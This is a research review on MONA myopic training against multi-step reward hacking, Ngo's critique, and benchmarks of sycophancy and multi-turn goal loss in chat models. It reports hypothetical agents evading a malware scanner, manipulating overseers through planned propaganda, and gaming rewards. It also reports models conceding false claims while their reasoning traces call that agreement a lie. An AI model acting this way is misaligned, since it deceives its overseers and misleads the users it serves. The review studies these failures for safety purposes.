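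Farquhar and colleagues formalize the difference using *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Under their Theorem 3.1, an ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every state and reward from then on. A MONA agent has one only over the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof follows chains of cause and effect. The checklist affects the grade for the budget under either method, but only ordinary training counts that grade towards the score for the checklist. The theorem thus follows almost directly from the objective, and it describes what training rewards without establishing what a trained model will try to do.

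The approval term goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. An approval-directed chess program would play the moves its overseer considers good, even if better ones exist. Christiano thought this loss of performance might be worthwhile because mistakes in the ratings should be less dangerous than mistakes in a goal. An apathetic overseer would get a lazy agent, but an agent with a slightly wrong goal might hide the problem and work against its overseer.

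### How MONA differs from ordinary chat training

Ordinary preference training on single replies has the same one-turn horizon. It would not reward the lax checklist for the easy grade that follows, so the safety argument applies to it too. The two methods differ in how they produce the scores.

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish "foresight-via-optimization", where the algorithm passes later rewards back to earlier actions, from "foresight-via-reward", where whoever sets the reward considers the future. Ordinary raters supply some foresight-via-reward if they happen to think ahead, while MONA makes thinking ahead part of the overseer's job. For the assistant with the customer list, an overseer who estimates the eventual benefit might score the question above the finished list, and the same myopic update would then teach the model to ask. If chat models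 trained on ordinary ratings neglect what users need later, the ratings may therefore be at fault, and a one-turn horizon might work well with better ratings.

MONA also limits the evidence behind the approval. The overseer may consult experts, read the agent's explanation of its plan or spend days on research, but must not base the approval on what actually happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing the approval by how much safety they preserve:

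- The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself, and approves actions that would help her do it. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive.
- She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
- She relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice that a trick will earn a high final score and bid up the approval without telling her that it is a trick.
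- She, or the agent, completes the task in a simulation, and the result determines the approval.
- She lets the real task run to its end and calculates the approval from the final reward. This is ordinary reinforcement learning again, with no safety benefit.

The last two options resemble the fixes that Gao and colleagues and *Iterative Policy Optimization* propose for turn-level training. Both include later outcomes in a turn's score, so they also reward any trick that improves the apparent outcome. In one MONA experiment, reward hacking returned when the approval was based on letting a frozen model finish the task.

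The conflict would disappear if the overseer could predict perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would collect. If the approval instead reflects the future reward a human expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation and an overseer who knows these future rewards.

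A developer can also choose an intermediate horizon, counting the rewards of the next few turns and using approval for everything after that. Longer horizons tend to produce more capable agents with more room for multi-step hacks, but not always. The MONA paper includes a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91, because the path that is better over two steps leads to a large loss afterward.

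### A short-sighted objective and a far-sighted model

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, attacked the case for myopia in a 2020 essay, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. He pointed out that myopic training need not produce a model that thinks only about the present. Take any approval function M(s, y), which assigns a value to each reply in each state, and define an ordinary reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

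$$R(s,y,s')=M(s,y)-\gamma\max_{y'}M(s',y')$$

Under R, each reply earns M(s, y) minus the discounted value of the best next reply. An agent that maximises long-run reward recovers the subtracted value by choosing that best next reply, so the best long-run total after reply y is exactly M(s, y). Far-sighted training on R and myopic training on M therefore have the same optimal policy. If the approval accurately reflects long-term usefulness, an agent that plans ahead will do well under either, so both can reinforce planning.

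Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence the training process. Suppose an agent could raise its own scores at certain moments. Ordinary training would teach it to seek out those moments, while myopic training would teach it only to exploit them when they came along. Ngo thought this advantage of myopic training would seldom matter in practice, because he doubted that an agent would stumble on a way to tamper with the training code. He took the manipulation of human overseers more seriously.

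Models can also pick up long-range behaviour from other parts of their training. A language model learns to predict one token at a time, yet it writes coherent paragraphs because it imitates text that people planned. Before preference training starts, a chat model has already trained on many accounts of people persuading, flattering and deceiving one another over long periods.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA comes with no guarantees, a concern they credit in large part to discussions such as Ngo's. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer. Or an agent might have goals that differ from its reward and choose an action now that commits its future self to pursuing them. Nothing in the reward encourages this, but training might still favour agents with that tendency because they are good in other ways. The researchers do not think this will necessarily happen.

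Their defence is narrower than the claim that Ngo criticised. A MONA agent may plan any number of steps ahead, but training should not reinforce a plan that depends on steps the overseer sees no reason to approve. A plan that the model learned outside this training can survive it, particularly if the early steps look harmless. Training with a one-turn horizon is therefore better evidence that the training did not create a manipulative habit than that the model lacks one.

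### Manipulating the person who approves

Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval it receives. An agent that explains its plan can make the plan sound better than it is, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that asking for explanations makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

Ngo argued that a careful overseer might be manipulated by text that the agent has not written yet. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it well, she in effect reads the propaganda, which may sway her into approving the opening. A poor prediction would spare her the propaganda, but then she could not tell a promising opening from a weak one. Ngo concluded that an overseer good enough to train a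 competitive agent would also be open to manipulation.

This argument is more convincing for some tasks than for others. An overseer judging whether the café chatbot should give up a sound rent figure needs to foresee that the woman will base decisions on the budget, but does not need to predict the chatbot's next ten messages word for word. Ngo's own comparison was building a rocket, where an overseer must know months in advance which nuts and bolts the design will need. For work like that, vague predictions would not be enough to train a competent agent.

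Farquhar and colleagues reply that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans, and that errors in judging them do less damage. One action gives an agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation, and the agent cannot first lead the overseer into an unfamiliar situation. Developers can also choose how much a single step includes and keep each step too small to do serious harm. The researchers admit that this limit could severely constrain an agent with strongly superhuman abilities, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

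In the comments on the blog post, one reader asked whether an agent trained on judges' opinions would simply learn actions that look good but achieve nothing. Someone replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer may approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book", but at the next step she can see that the agent is on the wrong page and approve going back. The agent is somewhat inefficient but still books the table. The person replying also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many such errors at little risk. This answer works for mistakes that soon become visible, but less well for a conversation where each agreeable reply seems reasonable and the damage appears only when the user signs a lease.

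### Good plans that the overseer cannot foresee

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate a drawback of their method, MONA, with a move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took Move 37, as it became known, for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have great difficulty producing a move like it, because an overseer who thinks a move is a blunder will not approve it.

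Everyday tasks have the same problem in a milder form. Ngo noted that if an agent sends an email, a myopic overseer has to decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary training, she can withhold reward until she sees the result, and the algorithm will assign credit to the earlier decision to send the email. She only has to recognise a good result, which is usually much easier than predicting one.

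Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, almost by definition, since ordinary training maximises total reward and MONA does not. They argue that some of the lost reward was undeserved. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is only an approximation, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the scoring, and people may be unable to tell which.

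The researchers advised against training the AI systems of early 2025 with MONA because they judged the drawbacks too great. Developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward, and the possible harm was limited. The researchers recommended improving monitoring first. They expected this approach to stop working as models became more capable, especially once models seemed able to copy themselves, so their advice depends on a system's abilities.

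They made an exception for safety properties where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer does not trust the monitor to catch them all. Suppose an agent tasked with making money online discovers ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer penalizes the agent for such detections in ordinary training, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no such incentive, because compressing the code would not make the action look more useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which selects for resistant bacteria.

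### Sycophancy within a single reply

None of this prevents the café chatbot from halving the rent. The apology gets a high score on the same turn the model writes it, so no later reward is involved. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve this kind of sycophancy. They class it as *single-step* reward hacking and recommend combining MONA with other methods, such as better tools to help people evaluate AI output.

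A single reply can also influence its own rating. Carroll and colleagues observe that raters in standard preference training judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have affected their judgment. Flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward facts can improve the rating within one turn. In the Bob example, if Bob rates the first conspiracy video after it has converted him, he gives it +100, and a horizon of one step no longer protects him.

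Foresight approval could still lower the concession's score, but the improvement would come from the overseer's judgement, which a developer could add to training with a horizon of any length.

The short horizon itself protects against sycophancy that raises ratings only in later turns. Suppose the chatbot praises the woman's business sense at turn two, and this makes her rate its advice more generously at turn ten. Conversation-level training reinforces the praise because of the later ratings, even if raters find it slightly irritating when it appears. Myopic training counts only the immediate reaction, so the irritation makes the praise less common. But if raters enjoy the praise at turn two, myopic training will reinforce it too.

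## Tests of finished models: giving way under repeated disagreement

The café chatbot gave in at the first objection. Other models hold out longer, and researchers have measured how long by having a simulated user disagree repeatedly.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 models on SYCON Bench, its set of 500 five-turn conversations. In 100 of them, the model has to defend an assigned position in a debate, and the user sends the same message four times, disagreeing without giving a reason. In the other 400, the user opens with a question that assumes a stereotype or a false claim, then defends the assumption with prewritten messages, for example by appealing to personal experience. GPT-4o judges every reply.

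The benchmark has two main scores. *Turn of Flip* is the average turn at which a model first departs from the position it should hold. Published scores range from below 1 to almost 5, so in practice the score is the average number of replies that held before the first departure. *Number of Flip* is the average number of times the model's position changes from one reply to the next. In a conversation where a model holds its position for two replies, concedes, returns to it and concedes again, the first score is 2 and the second is 3.

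In the debates, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 held for 0.83 replies on average and flipped 2.63 times. The 72-billion-parameter version held for 4.90 replies and hardly ever flipped. False facts were harder to resist. GPT-4o held for 4.67 replies in the debates but only 2.92 on false facts, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, held for 3.21. Ignorance explains some of these failures but probably not most. When Hong and colleagues asked models directly about the false assumptions they had initially let pass, the models called 51–75% of them false.

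### Twenty-five turns with a user who is wrong

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to as many as 25 turns and replaced the script with a simulated user who is sincere, persistent and mistaken. Before each message, the simulated user reads the last reply and picks one of 24 tactics, of which 23 are recognised fallacies and one is plain disagreement. It must bring a new argument every time and may never concede. The 200 opening questions come from the same sources as SYCON Bench's. Half assume a false fact and half assume a stereotype.

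Claude Sonnet 5 acts as the judge and scores each reply from 0 to 4, where 4 means the model firmly holds the correct position. A score of 0 is called *collapse* and ends the conversation. A reply counts as collapse only if the model asserts the false claim in its own voice as a general truth, so an apology or a concession "for the sake of argument" is not enough. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

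The percentages of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5, 10 and 25 were:

| Model | False fact, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 57 | 70 | 90 | 17 | 27 | 44 |
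| Olmo 3 7B Think | 57 | 70 | 88 | 25 | 45 | 62 |

The false-fact columns include conversations in which the model never gave the correct answer. This happened in 2–8% of cases for the four production models and 37% for the two Olmo models. The Olmo models also saw only the ten most recent turns. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the tested models and also played the user and the judge, which may have biased its own result.

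The rates depend heavily on the simulated user. Against SYCON Bench's fixed scripts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the false facts by turn 5, compared with 50% against the adaptive user. The rate was 33% when the adaptive user was limited to four strategies. When a weaker model played the user with all the tactics available, the rate was 46% at turn 5 and 75% at turn 25, compared with 92% at turn 25 for the stronger user. The model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20–26% for the other kinds of message. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have used emotional appeals when the model was already wavering.

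*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes SPINE's conversations as near-continuous cross-examination. Few people would argue about a subject like traffic-light sensors for 25 turns. FIGS also criticizes SYCON Bench for not distinguishing between giving in and changing one's mind for a good reason. A chatbot that never changed its answer would do very well on SPINE, but it would give poor advice to a café owner who had seen the local listings and knew the rent. FIGS therefore includes users who present real evidence, and it scores sympathy separately from agreement. Under pressure, the eight models tested tended to give in or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold and dismissive.

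### Does resistance wear down?

These totals would rise even at a constant risk per turn. A risk of 4% would give 18% after 5 turns and 64% after 25:

$$1-0.96^{5}\approx 0.18,\qquad 1-0.96^{25}\approx 0.64$$

Resistance wears down only if the chance of collapse at each turn, among conversations where the model hasn't yet collapsed, rises over time. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed in 65% of conversations on false facts by turn 25, which is almost what a constant 4% risk per turn would produce. But it had already collapsed in 45% by turn 10, compared with 34% under that constant risk, so its collapses came early.

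SPINE's published rates are detailed enough to work out the average risk per turn for each stretch of the conversation. On false facts, leaving out the conversations that started with a wrong answer, the percentages are:

| Model | Turns 2–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.5 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.1 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
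| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1 | 13.7 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.0 | 32.2 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 |

For most of these models, the risk of giving way falls as the argument goes on. The same is true of the stereotypes, where the per-turn risk stays below 1.5% for all four models after turn 10. The later figures come from few conversations, since only seven of Gemini's were still going after turn 10.

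The average risk of giving way can fall with each objection without the model becoming more stubborn, because the questions on which it gives way most easily drop out first. If half of the questions carry a constant 30% risk at each objection and the other half a constant 2%, the average risk starts at 16%. By the eleventh objection, nearly all the 30% questions have dropped out and the average is about 3%, although no question's risk has changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between the average risk among surviving runs and the risk along one particular run. The average could even fall while the risk rises within individual conversations.

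Selection of this kind cannot explain an increase, so Gemini's rise from 15% to 32% needs another explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra had a smaller increase on stereotypes, from no collapses in the first five turns to ten in the next five. The length of the conversation itself may have made these models more likely to give way, or the simulated user may have found better arguments after reading their replies. SPINE cannot distinguish between these explanations because the user's messages change as the conversation gets longer.

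Tang and colleagues also found in SPINE that a drop in the strength of a model's position did not reliably predict collapse. Claude Sonnet 5 lasted all 25 turns on 26 of the false facts, even though in every one of those conversations its position dropped sharply at some point or stayed very weak for two turns in a row.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) makes the strongest claim that the risk of failure rises, describing it as accelerating. It applies survival analysis, the statistics of time until failure, to conversations in which nine models faced up to eight challenges to a correct answer. In the held-out data, 88 of 140 conversations failed, on average at round 5.7. With a constant risk and the same number of failures, the average would be near round 3.9, so the failures did come late.

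These results call for caution because the challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to claims of expertise, and the more effective ones may have come in later rounds. The fitted models also look suspiciously accurate. One predicted the state of conversations at round eight with an error of 0.000, which suggests that its inputs contained information about how long each conversation had lasted.

Keeping the pressure the same is a cleaner test. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, did this with nine models acting as judges of other models' output. Models in this role also supply training rewards. A user challenged each verdict up to ten times. When the user repeated the same mild tactic, about 80% of verdicts survived, and the figure barely changed after the second turn. When the user adapted and made new arguments, about 80% survived the first challenge but only about 50% survived the tenth. After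 the first challenge, the judges abandoned around 5% of their remaining verdicts per turn, compared with about 20% on the first.

SYCON Bench's debates also repeat one message word for word, so they could show whether the risk of failure changes from turn to turn. But Turn of Flip is an average, which hides the pattern. A score of 2.5 could mean that half the conversations failed at once and half never did, or that they all lasted two or three replies. Where researchers have plotted the risk at each turn, the shape of the curve varies between models. In a task where an agent has to keep waiting instead of eating, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found a nearly flat curve for GPT-4o mini, an early spike for Qwen3-235B and two separate peaks for Llama 3.1 8B.

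### The effect of a long history

Researchers can also test for accumulation by asking the same question with and without a long history before it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, each in one continuous conversation. The students asked whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then placed these histories before ten requests for personal advice from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong.

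Without any history, the five models' rates ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a student's real conversations raised the rate by 25 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Unrelated synthetic chats of the same length added 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so much of the effect had little to do with the student. The Llama figures are less reliable because the model produced gibberish with many of the long histories, and the researchers excluded those cases.

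A short profile of the student had a larger effect than the full history for three of the models, adding 45 points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which probably accounts for part of this.

This design isolates the effect of earlier conversation because the final question stays the same. But the students were not arguing with the chatbot about the advice, and the study does not measure how the effect grows with each turn. A comparable test of pushback would insert the same objection early and late in otherwise matched conversations, which SPINE and SYCON Bench do not do.

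### Do models give in because they are unsure?

The easy cases that drop out early in SPINE might be questions on which the model was unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, argue that researchers often mistake uncertainty for sycophancy. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question many times over, usually 100, and measured how much the answers varied using the entropy

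$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

where p(a) is the share of the samples that chose answer a. If a model always picks the same answer, H is 0, and an even split between two answers gives 1. The researchers then let the model answer a shorter version of the question, had a user suggest a new wrong option, and asked the model whether it wanted to stay or switch.

Models switched answers more often when their sampled answers had varied. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when all its samples had agreed and 77% of the time otherwise. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Averaged over the seven models, the increase was 11 to 28 percentage points, depending on the subject.

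Uncertainty explains some of the switching, but much remains unexplained. Even when their answers were perfectly consistent, the models switched on an average of 29% of medical diagnosis questions, and Qwen 2.5 32B switched on 49%. Guo and colleagues call this remainder "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to preference training, but their experiment does not establish that cause because they tested no models from before that training. The models also switched away from some wrong answers, since the study did not require the first answer to be correct.

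Four of the models in SPINE expose a *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before its reply, sometimes in summarised form. SPINE reports how often this trace still contained the correct fact when the model gave in. For false facts, the figure was 83% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 50% for Claude Sonnet 5, counting only the cases that had a trace. For stereotypes, the four models ranged from 65% to 89%. In one conversation, DeepSeek had correctly explained that traffic lights detect metal, while the user insisted that they use weight sensors. At turn 12, DeepSeek's trace described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed without correcting the user.

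This makes it unlikely that the model had simply forgotten the answer or come to believe the user. But uncertainty may still have contributed, because a trace can mention a fact without showing how confident the model is in it. Olmo 3 Think's 65% on false facts probably understates how often it gave in despite having the right answer, because its 88 collapses include the 37 conversations in which it never stated the correct fact.

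### Before and after post-training

Developers make a chat model by *post-training* a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. If post-training causes models to give in, the chat model should do so more than the base model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found two behaviours with different origins.

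The first is deference to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already showed it, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. To compare models fairly, Yao and colleagues measured the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one in log-odds, and how much of this lead the suggestion removed, which they call the push. The answer changes to the suggested one only if

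$$\text{push}\ \ge\ \text{lead}$$

Post-training made the lead between 2 and 20 times larger. A chat model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model even when the suggestion shifts both equally. This also complicates Guo and colleagues' measure, because a model with artificially large leads will give the same answer 100 times whether or not it has good grounds for that answer.

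The second behaviour is dropping an answer after the user objects, which appeared mainly after post-training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always kept those they held most firmly. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped answers more often than its base model. Even among the fifth of answers they held most firmly, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52%. If the user instead named a wrong alternative, the post-trained models adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

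Results are less consistent for larger models and longer conversations. In SYCON Bench's debates, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its position after one disagreement in 94% of replies, compared with 45% for the chat version. For Qwen2.5 72B, the chat version did better, at 100% compared with 89% for the base version. Hong and colleagues found that most base models resisted stereotypes for longer than their chat versions, but found no clear difference on false facts.

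The Olmo results in SPINE don't establish whether post-training makes models more likely to give way. The base version collapsed on only 8% of stereotype questions, against 44% for Instruct and 62% for Think, but it often got stuck repeating one reply, and the judge counted a repeated correct reply as holding firm. Tang and colleagues therefore excluded the base version from their further analysis.

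Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found the opposite pattern on one test. Under up to four escalating rebuttals, three base models abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time, compared with 43–68% for the finished models. The results may differ from those of Yao and colleagues because these rebuttals included justifications and citations. When a base model's correct answer has only a small lead over the alternatives, a well-written argument might change it, while a bare "I don't think that's right" might not.

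Findings also differ on which stage of post-training matters. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Tülu 3, an open model, which gave in most after fine-tuning and less after preference training. OLMo 2, however, gave in more after each stage.

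For Olmo 3, however, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the model gave in to a single challenge 12% of the time before preference training and 32% after it. The researchers also changed the preference data, which makes this stronger evidence about causes. When they trained only on pairs in which a strong model's reply beat a weak model's, the rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the weak model's reply always won, it fell to 0.6%. Very little of the original preference data looks like an argument with a user, and a search found 11 examples in which the user corrects a fact. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also looked for sycophantic content in the data and found hardly any.

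### What this says about turn-level reward

Swapping the labels didn't change the training horizon, since every pair still compared single replies. Preference data can therefore make a model much more or much less likely to give in while the training remains myopic. The fine-tuning results also suggest that the horizon isn't the cause, because imitating examples involves no reward. An indirect effect is still possible, since other chat models may have written the examples after their own preference training.

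Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better than false facts because developers explicitly penalise endorsing stereotypes but do not similarly train models to defend a fact against a persistent user. They did not test this. If they are right and developers apply the penalty one reply at a time, turn-level training can produce resistance that lasts 25 turns.

None of this rules out the short reward horizon as a cause, because tests of finished models cannot show how those models would have behaved if trained with a different horizon. Finding out requires training two models from the same checkpoint with the same judges, and counting later outcomes towards the reward for earlier replies in only one of them.

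## Tests of finished models: losing the user's goal over several turns

A chatbot can go wrong over several turns even when the user never disagrees with it. People often start with a vague request and add details as they think of them, so the chatbot has to fit each one into a task it has already begun. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this by giving them the instructions for tasks with known answers one piece at a time.

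### Splitting an instruction into pieces

One task is a school arithmetic problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 and, finally, that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The right answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give three hours.

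GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the whole instruction and reveals at most one piece per turn, picking the piece that best fits the conversation and rephrasing it. The model under test is not told that more is coming. The software scores each full answer the model gives, and the best score in the conversation counts. This favours the split version, since a model that gets the whole instruction at once has only one try.

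Laban and colleagues ran 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 100 instructions for each of six tasks, ten times per instruction. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces, and the average loss was 39% of the original score. GPT-4.1's scores out of 100 were:

| Task | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
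|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column shows scores when the model received the same rephrased pieces as a bulleted list in a single message, which controls for rewording. Across all models, these scores averaged 95.1% of those on the full instruction, so rewording and lost information can explain only a small part of the drop.

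Spreading a task over several turns is not enough on its own to make a model lose the user's goal. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did no worse at translating a German document when the user supplied it two sentences at a time than when they received it all at once. New sentences leave the earlier translation intact, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. When new information can change the whole answer, even two messages can cause the problem. In a smaller test with unusually complex instructions, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs grew from 19 to 49 points when the instruction came in two messages.

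### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts. Let S be a model's scores on ten runs of the same instruction, and let P₉₀ and P₁₀ be the 90th and 10th percentiles. Then

$$\text{aptitude}=P_{90}(S),\qquad \text{unreliability}=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is how far its worst runs fall below them. Splitting the instructions over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. The researchers conclude that the models mostly became less reliable and lost only a little ability.

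That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are calculated. Four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. On these, an instruction that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so a fall in its success rate from 80% to 20% would change neither number. Even so, the small drop in aptitude means the models could still solve most of the problems some of the time.

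Making the output less random does not fix the unreliability in split conversations. When GPT-4o's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was lowered from 1 to 0, its unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In split conversations, it was still 29.7 with both GPT-4o and the simulated user at temperature 0. Some randomness remains at that setting, and Laban and colleagues think a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

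### How the conversations go wrong

Models often answer too soon. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when they gave it in the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models usually answered on the first turn, so there was little to compare. This is a correlation, and the problems that models answer early may also be the harder ones. Reminding GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions raised its average by only about one point.

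A model that answers before it has all the details must make up the missing ones, and these can persist in its later answers. In one conversation, the user asked Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invented four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and was still adjusting their calorie counts at turn four, even though the user had by then named the real pastries. It eventually calculated 40,000 calories for the cinnamon rolls and 45,000 for the blueberry muffins, both correct, but gave 45,000 as its answer instead of the total the user had asked for, which was 85,000.

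Answers also get longer as the conversation goes on. On the four tasks where Laban and colleagues measured this, the final answers in split conversations tended to be 20–300% longer than answers to full instructions. Even the correct programs were 27% longer, which suggests they contained leftover code from earlier attempts. When users supplied documents in batches for a summary, models neglected the middle batches. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to the newest batch, but only 8% each to the batches from turns two and three.

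Repeating the user's information helps somewhat. In one variant, a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restated all the information and asked it to try again. This raised GPT-4o's average over four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 when the same information came in a single opening message. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, probably from the model's own wrong answers.

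Agents with tools have similar trouble. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tests them on requests that the user adds to, revises or replaces. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% of the single-turn score, with particularly large drops in search and software engineering, even though the agents could make more tool calls in total. An agent can fail such a test by making one bad tool call or by pursuing a request that the user has already replaced, and we can't tell which happened from a drop in final accuracy.

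*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) comes closer to separating these failures by scoring six conversational abilities individually. Models' rankings on keeping up with a changing situation correlated only 0.47–0.64 with their rankings on four of the other abilities, including memory and working out what a user is referring to. So a model can remember what the user said and still combine it poorly. On the benchmark, models also produced executable content when the stated preconditions did not yet hold, and longer reasoning did little to prevent this.

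### A user who never objects

Much of this may depend on the simulated user. Laban and colleagues prompted it to act as a lazy user who volunteers as little as possible. After the model invents four pastries, the user doesn't object and only mentions that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls. A real person would probably ask why the model included a croissant.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, build their explanation on this silence. They argue that the model takes the user's next fragment as acceptance of its assumptions when the user means to replace them. Write C for the conversation so far, I for a possible intention behind it and R for the model's response. Then

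$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

The first factor is how well the model carries out a request it has understood, and the second is how likely it is to understand the request from the conversation. A model that understands half of its tasks and completes 95% of those will succeed about 48% of the time. Liu and colleagues think that models fill gaps in a request with whatever an average user would want. They consider this rational for a model trained to be helpful and often penalised for evasive replies.

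Their remedy is a *mediator*, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for a second model to carry out. To guide the mediator, another model compares failed split conversations with full instructions that succeeded, and writes a short list of rules. It works from five examples per task, which the researchers removed from the test. Average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks were:

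| Model | Full instruction | Split | Split, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(For GPT-5.2, the paper prints an average of 92.7 on full instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered 57–62% of the loss. Simpler aids helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A plain summary of the conversation raised its score from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, a system that stores facts and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues infer that forgetting is not the main problem.

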